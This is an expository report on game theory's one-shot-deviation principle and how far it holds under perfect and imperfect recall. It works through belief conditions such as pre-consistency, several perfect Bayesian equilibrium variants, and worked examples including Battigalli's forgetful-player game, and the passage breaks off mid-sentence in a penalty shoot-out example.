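# The one-shot-deviation principle and sequential rationality under imperfect recall

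## Strategies, beliefs and the two ways to test a plan

The one-shot-deviation principle is a result in game theory that makes it easier to check whether a plan is good. A player who will move several times could compare her plan with every other plan she could follow, but the number of alternatives grows very fast with the number of moves. In a large class of games, she can instead check one decision at a time, working out whether a different action there would give her a better result if she kept to the rest of the plan. This is enough because, in these games, a plan that no single change can improve can't be improved by any combination of changes.

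The oldest version of the one-shot-deviation principle applies to players who see everything that happens. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996), in *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, extended it to games with hidden information, where the benefit of a single change of action depends on what a player believes when her turn comes. It is less clear how much of the principle holds when a player also forgets things, and for one kind of forgetting, theorists disagree about what counts as a single change of action.

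### A tree with a hidden coin toss

Game theorists draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree. The tree starts from one point and branches at each move, and every path ends in a payoff for each player. A point where a player moves is called a decision point. At the other branching points, chance moves like an extra player with known probabilities.

Here is a small tree with a single player. Chance picks *l* or *r* with equal probability, and the player does not see which. She then chooses Out, which ends the game, or In. After In she moves once more, still without having seen the coin, and chooses *a* or *b*. Her payoffs are:

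| | after *l* | after *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 1 | 1 |
| In, then *a* | 4 | 0 |
| In, then *b* | 0 | 1 |

The tree has four decision points, but the player faces only two decisions, because she cannot act differently after *l* than after *r*. An **information set** is a group of decision points that the player who moves cannot tell apart. The two points where she chooses between In and Out form one information set (the In/Out set), and the two points where she chooses between *a* and *b* form another (the *a*/*b* set). Every point in an information set must offer the same actions, since otherwise she could tell the points apart by the actions available.

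A pure strategy fixes one action at each information set. The player has four: Out with *a*, Out with *b*, In with *a*, and In with *b*. Her strategy specifies *a* or *b* even if she plans to go Out. *Sequential Games*, the second part of a textbook by Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito, gives a reason: a player who plans backwards from the end must settle what she would do after In before she can know what In is worth. A **behavioural strategy** gives the probability of each action at each information set, for example In with probability 1/3 and *a* with probability 3/4. Pure strategies are the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

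At the *a*/*b* set the player also needs a belief about whether the coin landed *l* or *r*. An **assessment** combines a strategy for every player with beliefs, at every information set, about which decision point play has reached. As Bonanno (2010) describes in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, the beliefs concern what has already happened, and the strategy supplies the expectations about what will happen next.

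Her beliefs should fit her strategy, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, often ensures that they do. Suppose she goes In with probability 1/3. Then play reaches the *a*/*b* set after *l* with probability 1/2 × 1/3, and after *r* with the same probability, so her belief in *l* must be 1/2. If she instead goes Out for certain, play never reaches the *a*/*b* set and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The definition of an assessment then allows her to be sure, at that set, that the coin landed *r*. This is odd, since she could only have got there by her own choice, which has no bearing on the coin. The 1996 theorem depends on ruling out such beliefs.

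### What a player remembers

A player has **perfect recall** if she always remembers what she knew and what she did. The player in the In/Out tree has perfect recall because, when she chooses between *a* and *b*, she remembers going In, and she never knew how the coin fell. A player who lacks this property has **imperfect recall**. The same player would have imperfect recall in a modified tree where she sees the coin before choosing In but has forgotten how it fell by the time she chooses between *a* and *b*.

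The game tree alone is enough to check whether a player has perfect recall. For any two successive moves by the same player, Bonanno's definition requires every decision point in the later move's information set to follow the same action at the same earlier information set. In the original tree, both points of the *a*/*b* set follow the action In at the In/Out set, so the condition holds. In the modified tree, the player has different information sets after seeing *l* and after seeing *r*, but both lead to the same later set, so the condition fails.

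**Absentmindedness** is the form of imperfect recall in which one path of play passes through the same information set more than once. The usual example is a driver at a motorway exit who cannot tell whether she has already passed one just like it. Her case also fails the condition, which would require her first arrival at the set to follow an earlier visit, as her second does, when in fact no visit precedes it.

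Most of the theory of games in tree form assumes perfect recall, especially since a 1975 article by Reinhard Selten. According to Battigalli (1997), this is because theorists regard perfect recall as part of being rational. I think that is a substantive position and not an obvious one.

A person with a bad memory can still plan sensibly around it, and it makes sense to ask which plans are good for her.

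### Two tests of the same plan

Both tests rest on the payoff a player expects at an information set. Fix an assessment and an information set *I* where she moves. For each decision point *h* in *I*, let μ(*h*) be her belief that she is at *h*, and let V(*h*) be the payoff she can expect from *h* onwards if everyone, herself included, follows the strategy. Her expected payoff at *I* is then

u(*I*) = Σ μ(*h*) × V(*h*), summed over all decision points *h* in *I*.

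At the *a*/*b* set, a player who assigns probability *p* to *l* expects *p* × 4 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 4*p* from *a*, and *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − *p* from *b*.

A **one-shot deviation** changes the action at one information set and leaves the rest of the strategy the same. The two tests differ only in how much of the strategy the player may change at once.

| | Sequential rationality | Single-deviation test |
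|---|---|---|
| What she may change at *I* | her action at *I* and her actions at later information sets | her action at *I* only |
| What stays the same | her beliefs at *I* and the other players' strategies | her beliefs at *I*, the other players' strategies and her own later actions |
| Condition for a pass | at no information set does any such change raise u(*I*) | at no information set does any such change raise u(*I*) |
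| Bonanno's name | weakly local | strictly local |

Bonanno treats these as two definitions of sequential rationality and adopts the weakly local one for simplicity. He notes that with the strictly local one, he would have to add a condition on beliefs to make the two equivalent. In this report, "sequential rationality" always means the stronger property, in the left-hand column.

If no path visits an information set twice, one half of the equivalence is immediate. Changing one action is a change of strategy, so a sequentially rational plan passes the single-deviation test. Under the same restriction, it is enough to test pure actions, because the payoff from a random mix of actions at *I* is an average of the payoffs from the actions in the mix and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

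The other half reduces the number of comparisons needed to test a plan. A player with ten decisions, each between two actions, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pure strategies, but the single-deviation test takes only ten comparisons, one per decision. The example in Game Theory 101's *The One-Shot Deviation Principle* has sixteen such decisions, which give 65,536 strategies but only sixteen comparisons.

Both tests differ from checking that a plan is **ex ante optimal**, meaning that it has the highest expected payoff before play begins. An entry game in *Sequential Games* shows the difference. A firm decides whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can fight or give way. Fighting leaves the firm with −1 and the incumbent with 0, while giving way leaves each with 1. An incumbent who is certain that the firm will stay out expects 2 whatever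 he plans to do after entry, so planning to fight is ex ante optimal. But the plan fails the single-deviation test, because after entry he gets 0 by fighting and 1 by giving way.

### When everyone sees everything

In a game of perfect information, such as the entry game, each information set contains a single decision point. A player always knows where she is, so the calculation doesn't involve beliefs. The original principle is that, in finite games of this kind, if no player can gain by changing one action at one decision point, then no player can gain by any change of strategy from any decision point onwards. Strategies with this second property form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

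Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, explain why this is not obvious. Suppose a player moves at a point *x* and again at a later point *y*. The test at *x* takes her behaviour at *y* as given, so it might miss a gain she could get only by changing both actions together.

In a finite game, the one-shot test detects any plan that a player could improve by changing several actions. Suppose she gains by changing her actions at both *x* and a later point *y*. If the change at *y* raises her payoff from *y* onwards, the test detects it there. If not, she can drop that change without loss, so the change at *x* must help by itself, and the test detects it at *x*. With more than two changes, she starts from the last and works backwards, dropping each one that does not raise her payoff from the point where she makes it.

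The argument assumes that a loss or gain at *y* counts the same way when she looks ahead from *x*. Battigalli (2026) states this assumption explicitly in *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*. The equivalence needs preferences that are consistent over time, which a player who maximises expected payoff has. Battigalli takes the one-step property as the basic idea of rational planning, a kind of equilibrium between a player and her own later selves, and treats the stronger property as a consequence. With hidden information, the argument can also fail because her beliefs at *y* may not match what she expected at *x*.

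Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, credits the principle to David Blackwell, who formulated it in a 1965 paper on dynamic programming, the study of how one decision-maker should choose over many stages. It also applies to games because, once the other players' strategies are fixed, each player faces a decision problem of her own. Ray calls a plan "unimprovable" if no one-shot deviation from it raises the payoff, and "optimal" if no deviation of any kind does. The principle is that unimprovable plans are optimal.

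### Games without an end

Blackwell's problems could go on for ever, and the backward argument does not always work there, because two plans that differ at infinitely many points may have no last difference to start from.

Suppose a player says yes or no every day, forever. She gets 1 if she always says yes and 0 otherwise. Consider the plan "always no". If she says yes on one day and then returns to the plan, she still gets 0, so the plan passes the single-deviation test at every decision point. Saying yes on any finite number of days would not help either. But "always no" is not optimal, because "always yes" gives her 1.

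The same problem arises in games where, unlike in this one, a single no doesn't rule out the best payoff. *An Infinite Extensive Form* (Ray 2006) gives a variant in which the player gets 1 if she chooses *a* infinitely many times and 0 otherwise. Past mistakes don't affect her payoff here, yet "always *b*" still passes the test without being optimal.

The problem doesn't depend on ties either, at least in games with two players. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, two players take turns to stop or continue, and they always receive equal payoffs. Stopping in round *t* gives each player −1/*t* if *t* is odd and 1/*t* if *t* is even, and if nobody ever stops each gets 1. Suppose the odd-round player always continues and the even-round player always stops. Play then ends in round 2 with 1/2 each. If the even-round player continues once, play ends in round 4 and she gets only 1/4. The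 odd-round player would get a negative payoff by stopping. Every one-shot deviation therefore leaves the player who makes it strictly worse off, but the even-round player would get 1 if she never stopped.

In all these games, the effect of future choices on payoffs does not vanish as those choices become more distant. The usual remedy is to assume **continuity at infinity**, a condition from Fudenberg and Levine (1983). It requires that for any margin ε > 0 there is a stage *L* such that any two plays that agree up to stage *L* give payoffs less than ε apart. The yes/no game violates this condition because saying yes for ever and saying yes for a million days before the first no give payoffs that differ by 1, even though the two plays agree for a million days.

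If daily payoffs are bounded, discounting guarantees the condition. A player who discounts values a payoff at a fraction δ of the same payoff one day earlier. Suppose daily payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the discounted total is multiplied by 1 − δ to keep it in the same range. The totals from two plays that agree for the first *L* days then differ by at most 2δ^*L*. With δ = 0.9, what happens after day 51 changes the total by less than 0.01.

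Continuity at infinity restores the principle by requiring that the far future have a negligible effect on payoffs. Suppose some other plan beats the current one by ε. The player can follow the better plan until a late enough stage and then return to her original plan, losing less than ε by returning. This combined plan is still profitable and changes her original plan at only finitely many stages, so the backward argument finds a single profitable deviation within it. Battigalli notes that the principle therefore covers most endless games of interest, including repeated games and bargaining games with standard discounting. Hendon and colleagues rely on the same condition for endless games with hidden information.

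The condition is stronger than necessary. For games of perfect information, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that excluding upward jumps in the limit is enough. That is, if an endless play gives a player more than some amount, every play that matches it for long enough must also give her more than that amount. If the yes/no game is reversed, so that the player gets 0 for saying yes forever and 1 otherwise, her payoff still jumps in the limit, but downwards. The test works here because a single no improves on "always yes". Where each player moves only finitely often along any path, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger need no continuity condition, because every player then has a last decision from which the argument can start.

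## Checking one decision at a time when players remember everything

With hidden information, a bad plan can pass the single-deviation test. Suppose the player in the In/Out tree plans Out, then *b*, and would be certain after going In that the coin had landed *r*. At the In/Out set, she gives each side of the coin probability 1/2, so Out gives her 1 and In followed by *b* gives her 0.5. At the *a*/*b* set, given her certainty about *r*, *b* gives her 1 and *a* gives her 0. Changing only one action would lower her payoff at either set, so the plan passes. But at the In/Out set, changing both actions to In followed by *a* would give her 2, twice as much as Out.

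The test fails because she values *a* differently at the two sets. At the In/Out set, she expects *a* to give her 2, but at the *a*/*b* set she would expect it to give her 0. Bayes' rule allows the later belief if the rule applies only at sets her plan reaches. If her belief at the *a*/*b* set is 1/2 instead, *a* gives 2 and *b* gives 0.5, and the test detects the mistake.

She doesn't have to be certain. If she assigns *l* probability *p*, then *b* is at least as good as *a* whenever 1 − *p* ≥ 4*p*, so the bad plan passes for any *p* up to 1/5.

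*Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (Graf, Engesser and Nebel, 2024) gives an example in which a player who moves twice could gain by changing just one action, but the single-deviation test does not detect it. Changing her action at the later information set would lower her expected payoff from 2 to 0 as calculated there, but raise it from 1 to 2 as calculated at her earlier set. The test evaluates each change only at the set where she makes it.

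### Linking beliefs at successive information sets

In *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1992) gave a weak condition on beliefs, known as **pre-consistency**, that is enough to restore the principle. They developed it further in their 1996 article. In *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, Milchtaich (2026) says pre-consistency requires a player to derive her beliefs at a later information set from her beliefs at an earlier one whenever possible, and traces the condition to a 1991 article by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole.

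To write this as a formula, let *I* and *J* be two information sets of the same player, with *J* after *I*, and let τ be any strategy she could follow from *I* onwards. Suppose play starts at *I*, with her beliefs there as the starting probabilities, and everyone else follows the assessment. Let P(*h*) be the probability that play then reaches the decision point *h*, and let P(*J*) be the sum of these probabilities over all the points in *J*. Pre-consistency requires that, whenever P(*J*) > 0,

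μ(*h*) = P(*h*) / P(*J*) for every decision point *h* in *J*.

Since τ can be any strategy, the formula also applies to information sets she would reach only by departing from her plan. In the In/Out tree, if τ assigns In any probability *x* > 0, her belief in *l* at the *a*/*b* set must be (*x*/2) / *x* = 1/2, even if her actual plan is Out.

Her beliefs can change between two information sets if someone else moves in between. Suppose that after In, a second player sees the coin and may end the game. He always lets it continue after *l*, but only half the time after *r*. If she goes In, play reaches the *a*/*b* set after *l* with probability 1/2 and after *r* with probability 1/4, so her belief in *l* must be 2/3. If he always ended the game, P(*J*) would be zero whatever she did, and any belief would satisfy the formula.

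Hendon and colleagues proved that, in a finite game with perfect recall, an assessment with pre-consistent beliefs is sequentially rational if and only if it passes the single-deviation test. The proof only has to show that passing the test is enough for sequential rationality.

### Why the test is enough

The proof follows the backward argument for games of perfect information, with one extra step for beliefs. Suppose an assessment passes the test, but at some information set *I* a player could still do better by switching to another strategy τ. In a finite game, τ differs from her original strategy at finitely many sets, and only the changes at *I* or later matter. Let *J* be one of these later sets, or *I* itself, where τ makes a change and makes none afterward.

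Perfect recall gives "after" a clear meaning here. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021) explain in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* that under perfect recall a player's information sets form a tree. If *J* comes after *I*, every decision point in *J* follows some point in *I*, and no path passes through *J* twice.

Now undo the change at *J* and keep the rest of τ. If play cannot reach *J* from *I* under τ, this makes no difference to her expected payoff at *I*. Otherwise, that payoff has two parts:

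u(*I*) = [contribution of the paths that miss *J*] + P(*J*) × Σ (P(*h*) / P(*J*)) × V(*h*), summed over all decision points *h* in *J*.

Her action at *J* affects only the values V(*h*). It has no effect on the paths that miss *J*, and P(*J*) depends only on what happens before she gets there.

The fractions P(*h*) / P(*J*) are the probabilities she assigns to the points of *J* when she looks ahead from *I*. By Bayes' rule and pre-consistency, these fractions equal her beliefs μ(*h*) at *J*, so the sum is the payoff she would expect on reaching *J*. Since τ makes no changes after *J*, following τ from there is a one-shot deviation from her original strategy. The assessment passes the test at *J*, so going back to the original action does not lower the sum, and therefore does not lower u(*I*).

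Undoing this change does not lower the player's expected payoff at *I*. We can repeat this step, each time undoing a last remaining change, until she is back to her original strategy. Her expected payoff at *I* is then at least as high as it was under τ, so τ could not have been an improvement.

The proof also needs perfect recall because it compares many strategies using the player's one set of beliefs at *J*, and those beliefs have to be right for all of them. Milchtaich shows why they can be. A player with perfect recall has taken the same actions on the way to every point in *J*, so the probabilities of those actions cancel in P(*h*) / P(*J*), as *x* did in the In/Out tree. The ratio then depends only on chance and the other players. If she forgets her own actions, the cancellation can fail, and there may be no single set of beliefs that is right for every strategy.

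The bad plan in the In/Out tree passes the one-decision check because the Bayes step fails. Let τ be the plan of playing In, then *a*, which gives 2. If the player is certain of *r* at the *a*/*b* information set, switching from *a* back to *b* raises her expected payoff there from 0 to 1. But the same switch lowers her expected payoff at the In/Out information set from 2 to 0.5.

### How much of the link is necessary

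In *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games*, Perea (2002) asked how far pre-consistency can be weakened while preserving the one-deviation property. An assessment has this property if, for all possible payoffs at the ends of the tree, a player who cannot gain by deviating at any single information set also cannot gain by deviating at any collection of them. Perea showed that a weaker version of pre-consistency, **updating consistency**, is necessary and sufficient for the property.

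Perea's result that the condition is necessary implies that, when it fails, there are some payoffs for which the test would approve a bad plan. The test can still reject a bad plan under other payoffs. Suppose the player in the In/Out tree would give *l* probability 0.4 after going In. This breaks the link, but with the original payoffs she would expect 1.6 from *a* and 0.6 from *b*, so the test still rejects "Out, then *b*".

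For example, let *a* mean buying a ticket that costs 0.45 and pays 1 if the coin landed *l*, and let *b* mean declining it. Declining and going Out both give 0. With a belief of 0.4 in *l*, she expects to lose 0.05 on the ticket, so she plans to decline. Going In and declining is no better than going Out, so "Out, then decline" passes the test at both information sets. But at the In/Out set the chance of *l* is 1/2, so going In and buying the ticket has an expected payoff of 0.05.

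The same trick works for any belief below 1/2 if the price lies between that belief and 1/2. For a belief above 1/2, it works with a ticket on *r*. On this tree, then, 1/2 is the only belief that makes the test reliable for all payoffs.

A condition that is necessary for the single-deviation test to be valid cannot restrict what a player believes at her first information set, because the proof works whatever she believes there. The test can therefore be valid even when those beliefs are strange. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) gives an example in which chance picks state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and player 1 chooses an experiment without seeing the state. Player 2 sees the experiment and its result, and then acts. One experiment always gives a result of 1 in state 1 and gives it half the time in state 0, so a result of 1 should raise the probability of state 1 to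 2/3. But if player 2 did not expect this experiment, some definitions of equilibrium let player 2 conclude from a result of 1 that the state is certainly 0. That is hard to defend, since player 1 knew nothing about the state. The single-deviation test still works, though, because player 2 moves only once and has no earlier beliefs to contradict.

The principle also doesn't require beliefs at two information sets to be linked when neither set comes after the other. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, Isa chooses Left or Right while Joe chooses whether to quit or continue. Isa is sure that Joe will quit. If he continues, she learns the same thing about him whether she chose Left or Right. But a rule that only requires her to update her earlier beliefs whenever possible lets her believe different things about him after Left than after Right.

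### Carrying out the check

For a given assessment, the check has five steps.

1. Confirm that every player has perfect recall and that the game is finite or satisfies continuity at infinity.
2. Write down the whole assessment, including the actions and beliefs at information sets that the strategies never reach.
3. Check the beliefs. For each information set *J* that follows another set of the same player, take the most recent such set, *I*. Start from her beliefs at *I*, let her take the actions that lead to *J* with certainty, and let chance and the other players follow their strategies. If play can reach *J*, her belief in each of its points must be the probability of reaching that point divided by the probability of reaching *J*. If it cannot, *J* needs no check.
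4. At each information set, work out the player's expected payoff from each action, using her beliefs there and the assessment's strategies for everything that happens later.
5. Compare the actions. Every action that the strategy uses with positive probability must have the highest expected payoff at its information set.

If every information set passes, the assessment is sequentially rational, but this conclusion depends on the link between beliefs. A failure at step 5 rules out sequential rationality whatever the outcome of step 3.

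In the In/Out tree, step 3 fixes the belief at the *a*/*b* set at 1/2 for every strategy. At that set, *a* gives 2 and *b* gives 0.5, so she must choose *a* for certain. Given *a*, In gives 2 and Out gives 1, so she must also choose In. "In, then *a*" is therefore the only strategy that passes. The behavioural strategy of choosing In with probability 1/3 and then *a* with probability 3/4 fails at both sets, because it puts positive probability on Out and on *b*.

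Graf and colleagues turn the last two steps into algebra. Let σ(*c*) be the probability of action *c* at *I*, and let u(*I*, *c*) be the expected payoff from taking *c* there and following the strategy afterwards. Each action must satisfy

u(*I*, *c*) − u(*I*) ≤ 0 and σ(*c*) × (u(*I*, *c*) − u(*I*)) = 0.

The inequality means that no action does better than the strategy, and the equation means that every action the strategy uses does exactly as well as the strategy itself. For the mixed strategy above, u(*I*) at the *a*/*b* set is 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 1.625, so *a* violates the inequality by 0.375. Graf and colleagues add equations for the beliefs to get a finite system whose solutions are exactly the game's sequential equilibria, and they wrote a program that solves it. The one-shot-deviation principle allows them to write the conditions one action at a time.

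### Equilibrium concepts and the belief condition

Whether someone looking for an equilibrium can skip step 3 depends on the definition of equilibrium. **Sequential equilibrium**, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, combines sequential rationality with a demanding condition on beliefs. The assessment must be the limit of assessments in which every player takes every action with positive probability and forms beliefs by Bayes' rule.

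This guarantees the link because, when every action has positive probability, play can reach every information set, and Bayes' rule then connects a player's beliefs at successive sets. The probabilities of her own actions cancel, and the connection still holds as the small probabilities shrink to zero, unless the other players' strategies make the later set unreachable. In the In/Out tree, a player who plans Out but goes In by mistake with probability ε gives *l* probability 1/2 at the *a*/*b* set, however small ε is.

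**Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium** requires sequential rationality, but applies Bayes' rule only at information sets that the strategies reach. A player who plans Out may therefore be certain of *r* after In. "Out, then *b*" is still not a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because the player would gain by playing In and then *a*, so the plan is not sequentially rational. Using the single-deviation test as a shortcut would miss this gain and wrongly admit the plan.

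Many versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium lie between these two definitions, and it is often unclear which one an author means. According to Watson, applied papers commonly appeal to "Bayes' rule where applicable" without saying where it applies, and some never define the equilibrium concept. His own condition, plain consistency, requires a player to update separately about matters she considers independent as she moves from one information set to the next. If applied to the coin and the player's own choice in the In/Out tree, it requires her to keep her belief in *l* at 1/2 after going In.

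A recent definition by Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, does not tie her belief down in this way. It requires that all beliefs come from one conditional probability system, which gives probabilities conditional on any event, even one with probability zero. These must obey the chain rule, which in this case is

P(*l* and In) = P(*l* given In) × P(In).

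If she plans Out, both P(In) and P(*l* and In) are zero, and the equation holds for any value of P(*l* given In). She may therefore be certain of *r*. Since Merotto and Wolitzky test each strategy against all of a player's alternatives, "Out, then *b*" is not an equilibrium under their definition either. But their belief condition is too weak to justify the single-deviation test. If Out gave her 3 instead of 1, "Out, then *b*" and her odd certainty of *r* would together form an equilibrium.

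Bonanno's version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium has the same gap, and he says the single-deviation test would need an extra condition, pre-consistency. A stricter condition from Fudenberg and Tirole, "no signaling what you don't know", closes the gap. It requires that when a player takes the same action at two points she cannot tell apart, their relative probability stays the same, so going In cannot change her belief about the coin.

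Merotto and Wolitzky allow beliefs that sequential equilibrium rules out, because one player's deviation may suggest that another player deviated too. In their main example, firms A and B decide at the same time whether to invest, and firm C then decides after observing only B's choice. A firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2. All three are expected to invest, but B does not. In a sequential equilibrium, C must still believe that A invested, so C expects to earn 1/2 from investing and invests. Under Merotto and Wolitzky's definition, C may suspect that some shock hit both A and B, and it stays out if it thinks A probably did not invest.

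That is a good argument for letting a player connect other players' mistakes, but a much less persuasive one for letting her connect her own mistake to a coin she has not seen. If Merotto and Wolitzky's definition also included pre-consistency's link between a player's successive beliefs, the single-deviation test would be valid, and C could still suspect a shock because C moves only once.

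## Checking the plan of a player who forgets

A player who forgets can still test her plan against single deviations, but a plan that passes may no longer be sequentially rational. The proof for perfect recall requires that the player know, at each later information set, which changes she made on her way there. In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, Battigalli (1997) gives a one-player game in which she lacks this knowledge at a later set.

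The player can stop at once and get 3. If she goes on, a fair coin lands *l* or *r*, and she sees the result. She can then exit or go down. If she goes down, she forgets how the coin landed and must choose Left or Right. Her payoffs after going on are:

| | after *l* | after *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | 2 | 2 |
| Down, then Left | 5 | 0 |
| Down, then Right | 0 | 6 |

She has four information sets: the start, the set after *l*, the set after *r*, and the Left/Right set, which contains one point after *l* and one after *r*. No path passes through any of them twice, so she is forgetful but not absentminded.

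Her best plan is to go on, exit after *l*, go down after *r*, and choose Right. It gives her 2 or 6 with equal probability, an average of 4, and it passes the test everywhere. At the start, stopping would give her 3. After *l*, exiting gives 2, while going down would give 0 because she would then choose Right. After *r*, going down gives 6 and exiting gives 2. At the Left/Right set, she infers that the coin landed *r*, since under her plan she gets there only in that case, so Right gives 6 and Left gives 0.

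After *l*, however, she would get 5 instead of 2 by changing two actions, going down and then choosing Left, so the plan is not sequentially rational. No other plan is sequentially rational either, because she can get 5 after *l* only if she is certain to choose Left, and 6 after *r* only if she is certain to choose Right, but she makes both choices at the same information set.

The proof fails at the step that undoes her last change. Suppose that after *l* she has switched to "down, then Left". At the Left/Right set, she believes that the coin landed *r*, so going back from Left to Right appears to raise her payoff from 0 to 6. Judged from the set after *l*, the same change lowers her payoff from 5 to 0.

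No belief can remove this mismatch, unlike the similar one in the In/Out tree, which came from an odd belief and disappeared under a better one. If she starts from the set after *l* and goes down, she can only reach the point that follows *l*, so pre-consistency requires her to be certain of *l* at the Left/Right set. The same reasoning from the set after *r* requires her to be certain of *r* there.

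The same trouble can arise when a player forgets her own action. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a player chooses left or right, forgets her choice, and chooses again. Two lefts give her 1, two rights give her 2, and a mismatch gives her nothing. "Left twice" passes the test because changing either choice alone produces a mismatch. It would still pass if two rights gave her a million, so a passing plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

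### Changing the plan after the coin toss

Theorists disagree about whether the player in Battigalli's game has a reason to abandon her best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call a strategy time consistent if, at every information set it reaches, no other strategy for the rest of the game would give a higher expected payoff. The best plan is time inconsistent by this definition, because after *l* she would prefer "down, then Left".

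Battigalli replies that the player cannot carry out the switch. Her original plan also leads to the Left/Right set, so when she gets there she will see no sign that anything has changed. She will assume that she followed the plan, infer that the coin landed *r*, choose Right and get 0. He adds a version in which a second person with the same payoffs makes the last choice. The first person has no reason to go down after *l*, because the second would then infer that the coin had landed *r*.

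I find this reply convincing for the game as drawn. If she could leave herself a note, the two points of the Left/Right set would belong to separate information sets, and she could go down after either result and average 5.5. But that would be a different game, and Piccione and Rubinstein exclude external memory aids. Remembering a plan she made after the toss would work like a note, since she could infer from it how the coin had landed. Battigalli assumes only that she remembers the plan she made at the start.

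Piccione and Rubinstein are also more cautious than the label "time inconsistent" suggests. They call time consistency "a very strong criterion" and note that it assumes she can commit to future actions. They think a complete model should specify when she makes her decisions and how far she can use what she knows after the toss to influence her later choice.

Battigalli's own criterion is **constrained time consistency**. When a player reconsiders her plan at an information set it reaches, she may change her actions there and at any sets the original plan would never reach. She expects to follow the original plan at every other set it reaches, because she could not tell there that she had changed course. A plan is constrained time consistent if no such change raises her expected payoff.

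With perfect recall, this is equivalent to ordinary time consistency. A player who departs from a plan that involves no randomisation remembers doing so, and following the plan would not have led her to any of the information sets she reaches afterwards. She can therefore change everything she does from then on.

In Battigalli's game, the best plan reaches all four information sets, so after *l* the player may change only her action at that point. Going down there without changing her other actions would give her 0, so the best plan is constrained time consistent.

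The same is true of the mirror-image plan, which is to go on, go down after *l*, exit after *r*, and choose Left. This plan gives her 5 or 2, an average of 3.5, which is more than she would get by stopping at the start. After *r*, going down would give her 0, because she would then choose Left. At the Left/Right set, she is certain that the coin landed *l*, so Left is her best choice. To reach the better plan, she would have to change all three of her later actions at once.

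Stopping at once can also pass the single-deviation test if she expects to play badly after going on. Suppose she expects to go down for certain after *l* and with probability 5/6 after *r*, and then to choose Left with probability 2/3. At the Left/Right set, Bayes' rule gives *l* a probability of 1 / (1 + 5/6) = 6/11, and both actions are worth 30/11. After *l*, going down is worth 10/3, which is more than exiting. After *r*, going down and exiting are both worth 2. Going on is therefore worth 8/3 on average, less than the 3 she gets by stopping.

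This third plan is not constrained time consistent. Stopping prevents her from reaching any of the later sets, so she may continue instead and change her actions at all of them, which would give her 4.

| Plan | Expected payoff | Passes the single-deviation test | Constrained time consistent | Ex ante optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit after *l*, down after *r*, Right | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Down after *l*, exit after *r*, Left | 3.5 | yes | yes | no |
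| Stop at once, expecting to play badly | 3 | yes | no | no |

Battigalli proves that every ex ante optimal plan is constrained time consistent. He also shows that a plan to end the game immediately, made by a player who knows she is at the start, is constrained time consistent only if it is optimal. The second result assumes that her later self correctly guesses the new plan from the fact that the game has not ended. He finds this assumption more plausible for one person at different times than for two separate people.

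### One player as several agents

The single-deviation test treats a player as if someone else controlled her other choices. The **agent form** of a game models this by giving each information set to a separate agent with the original player's payoffs. A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could raise her ex ante expected payoff by changing only her own strategy. Without absentmindedness, a strategy passes the test at every information set it reaches exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the agent form.

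An ex ante optimal plan passes the check at every information set it reaches. As in the proof for perfect recall, changing an action at one set affects only the paths through it. A change that helped the player there would also raise her expected payoff before play, so the plan would not have been optimal.

Constrained time consistency is stricter than passing the test at these sets. Battigalli shows that a plan satisfies it exactly when the plan passes the test no matter what the player expects to do at the sets the plan never reaches. Stopping at once is not constrained time consistent, because it passes the test only under certain expectations about what would happen if the player went on.

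An inferior plan can pass even the stronger test of sequential rationality. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a game with the following structure; the payoffs are mine. A player comes to a red door and a blue door in random order, and at each she can stop or go on. She sees the door's colour but never remembers whether she has already passed the other door. Stopping at the first door gives her 3, stopping at the second gives her 0, and passing both gives her 2.

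Suppose she plans to go on at both doors. When she reaches the red door, it is equally likely to be her first or her second. Stopping there would give her 1.5 on average. Going on at red but stopping at blue would give her 0 if red is the first door and 2 if it is the second, an average of 1. Both are less than the 2 she gets from her plan, and the same holds at the blue door, so the plan is sequentially rational. Yet a plan to stop at both doors would always end at the first one and give her 3. She cannot get this improvement by changing her plan at the red door, because she may already have passed the blue one.

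Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, identifies how much a player may forget before this happens. Every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if all players have what he calls a-loss recall, which means that a player forgets something she observed only if she could have recovered it by remembering her own past actions. The player in Battigalli's game fails this condition because she went down in both cases, so remembering her action would not tell her how the coin had landed.

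Kline finds a one-player game without a-loss recall whose only sequential equilibrium gives a payoff of 1.5, though another strategy gives 2. He also finds one with no sequential equilibrium. Every finite one-player game still has a Nash equilibrium, since with one player this is just an ex ante optimal strategy.

### A penalty shoot-out without an equilibrium

With two players, even a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies may not exist. Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, gave a counterexample, which Tewolde and colleagues turned into a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets her choice, and chooses again just before kicking. She can score only if she picks the same side twice and the goalkeeper, who sees neither choice, jumps to the other side. A goal gives her 3, anything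 else gives her −1, and the goalkeeper's payoff is the negative of hers.

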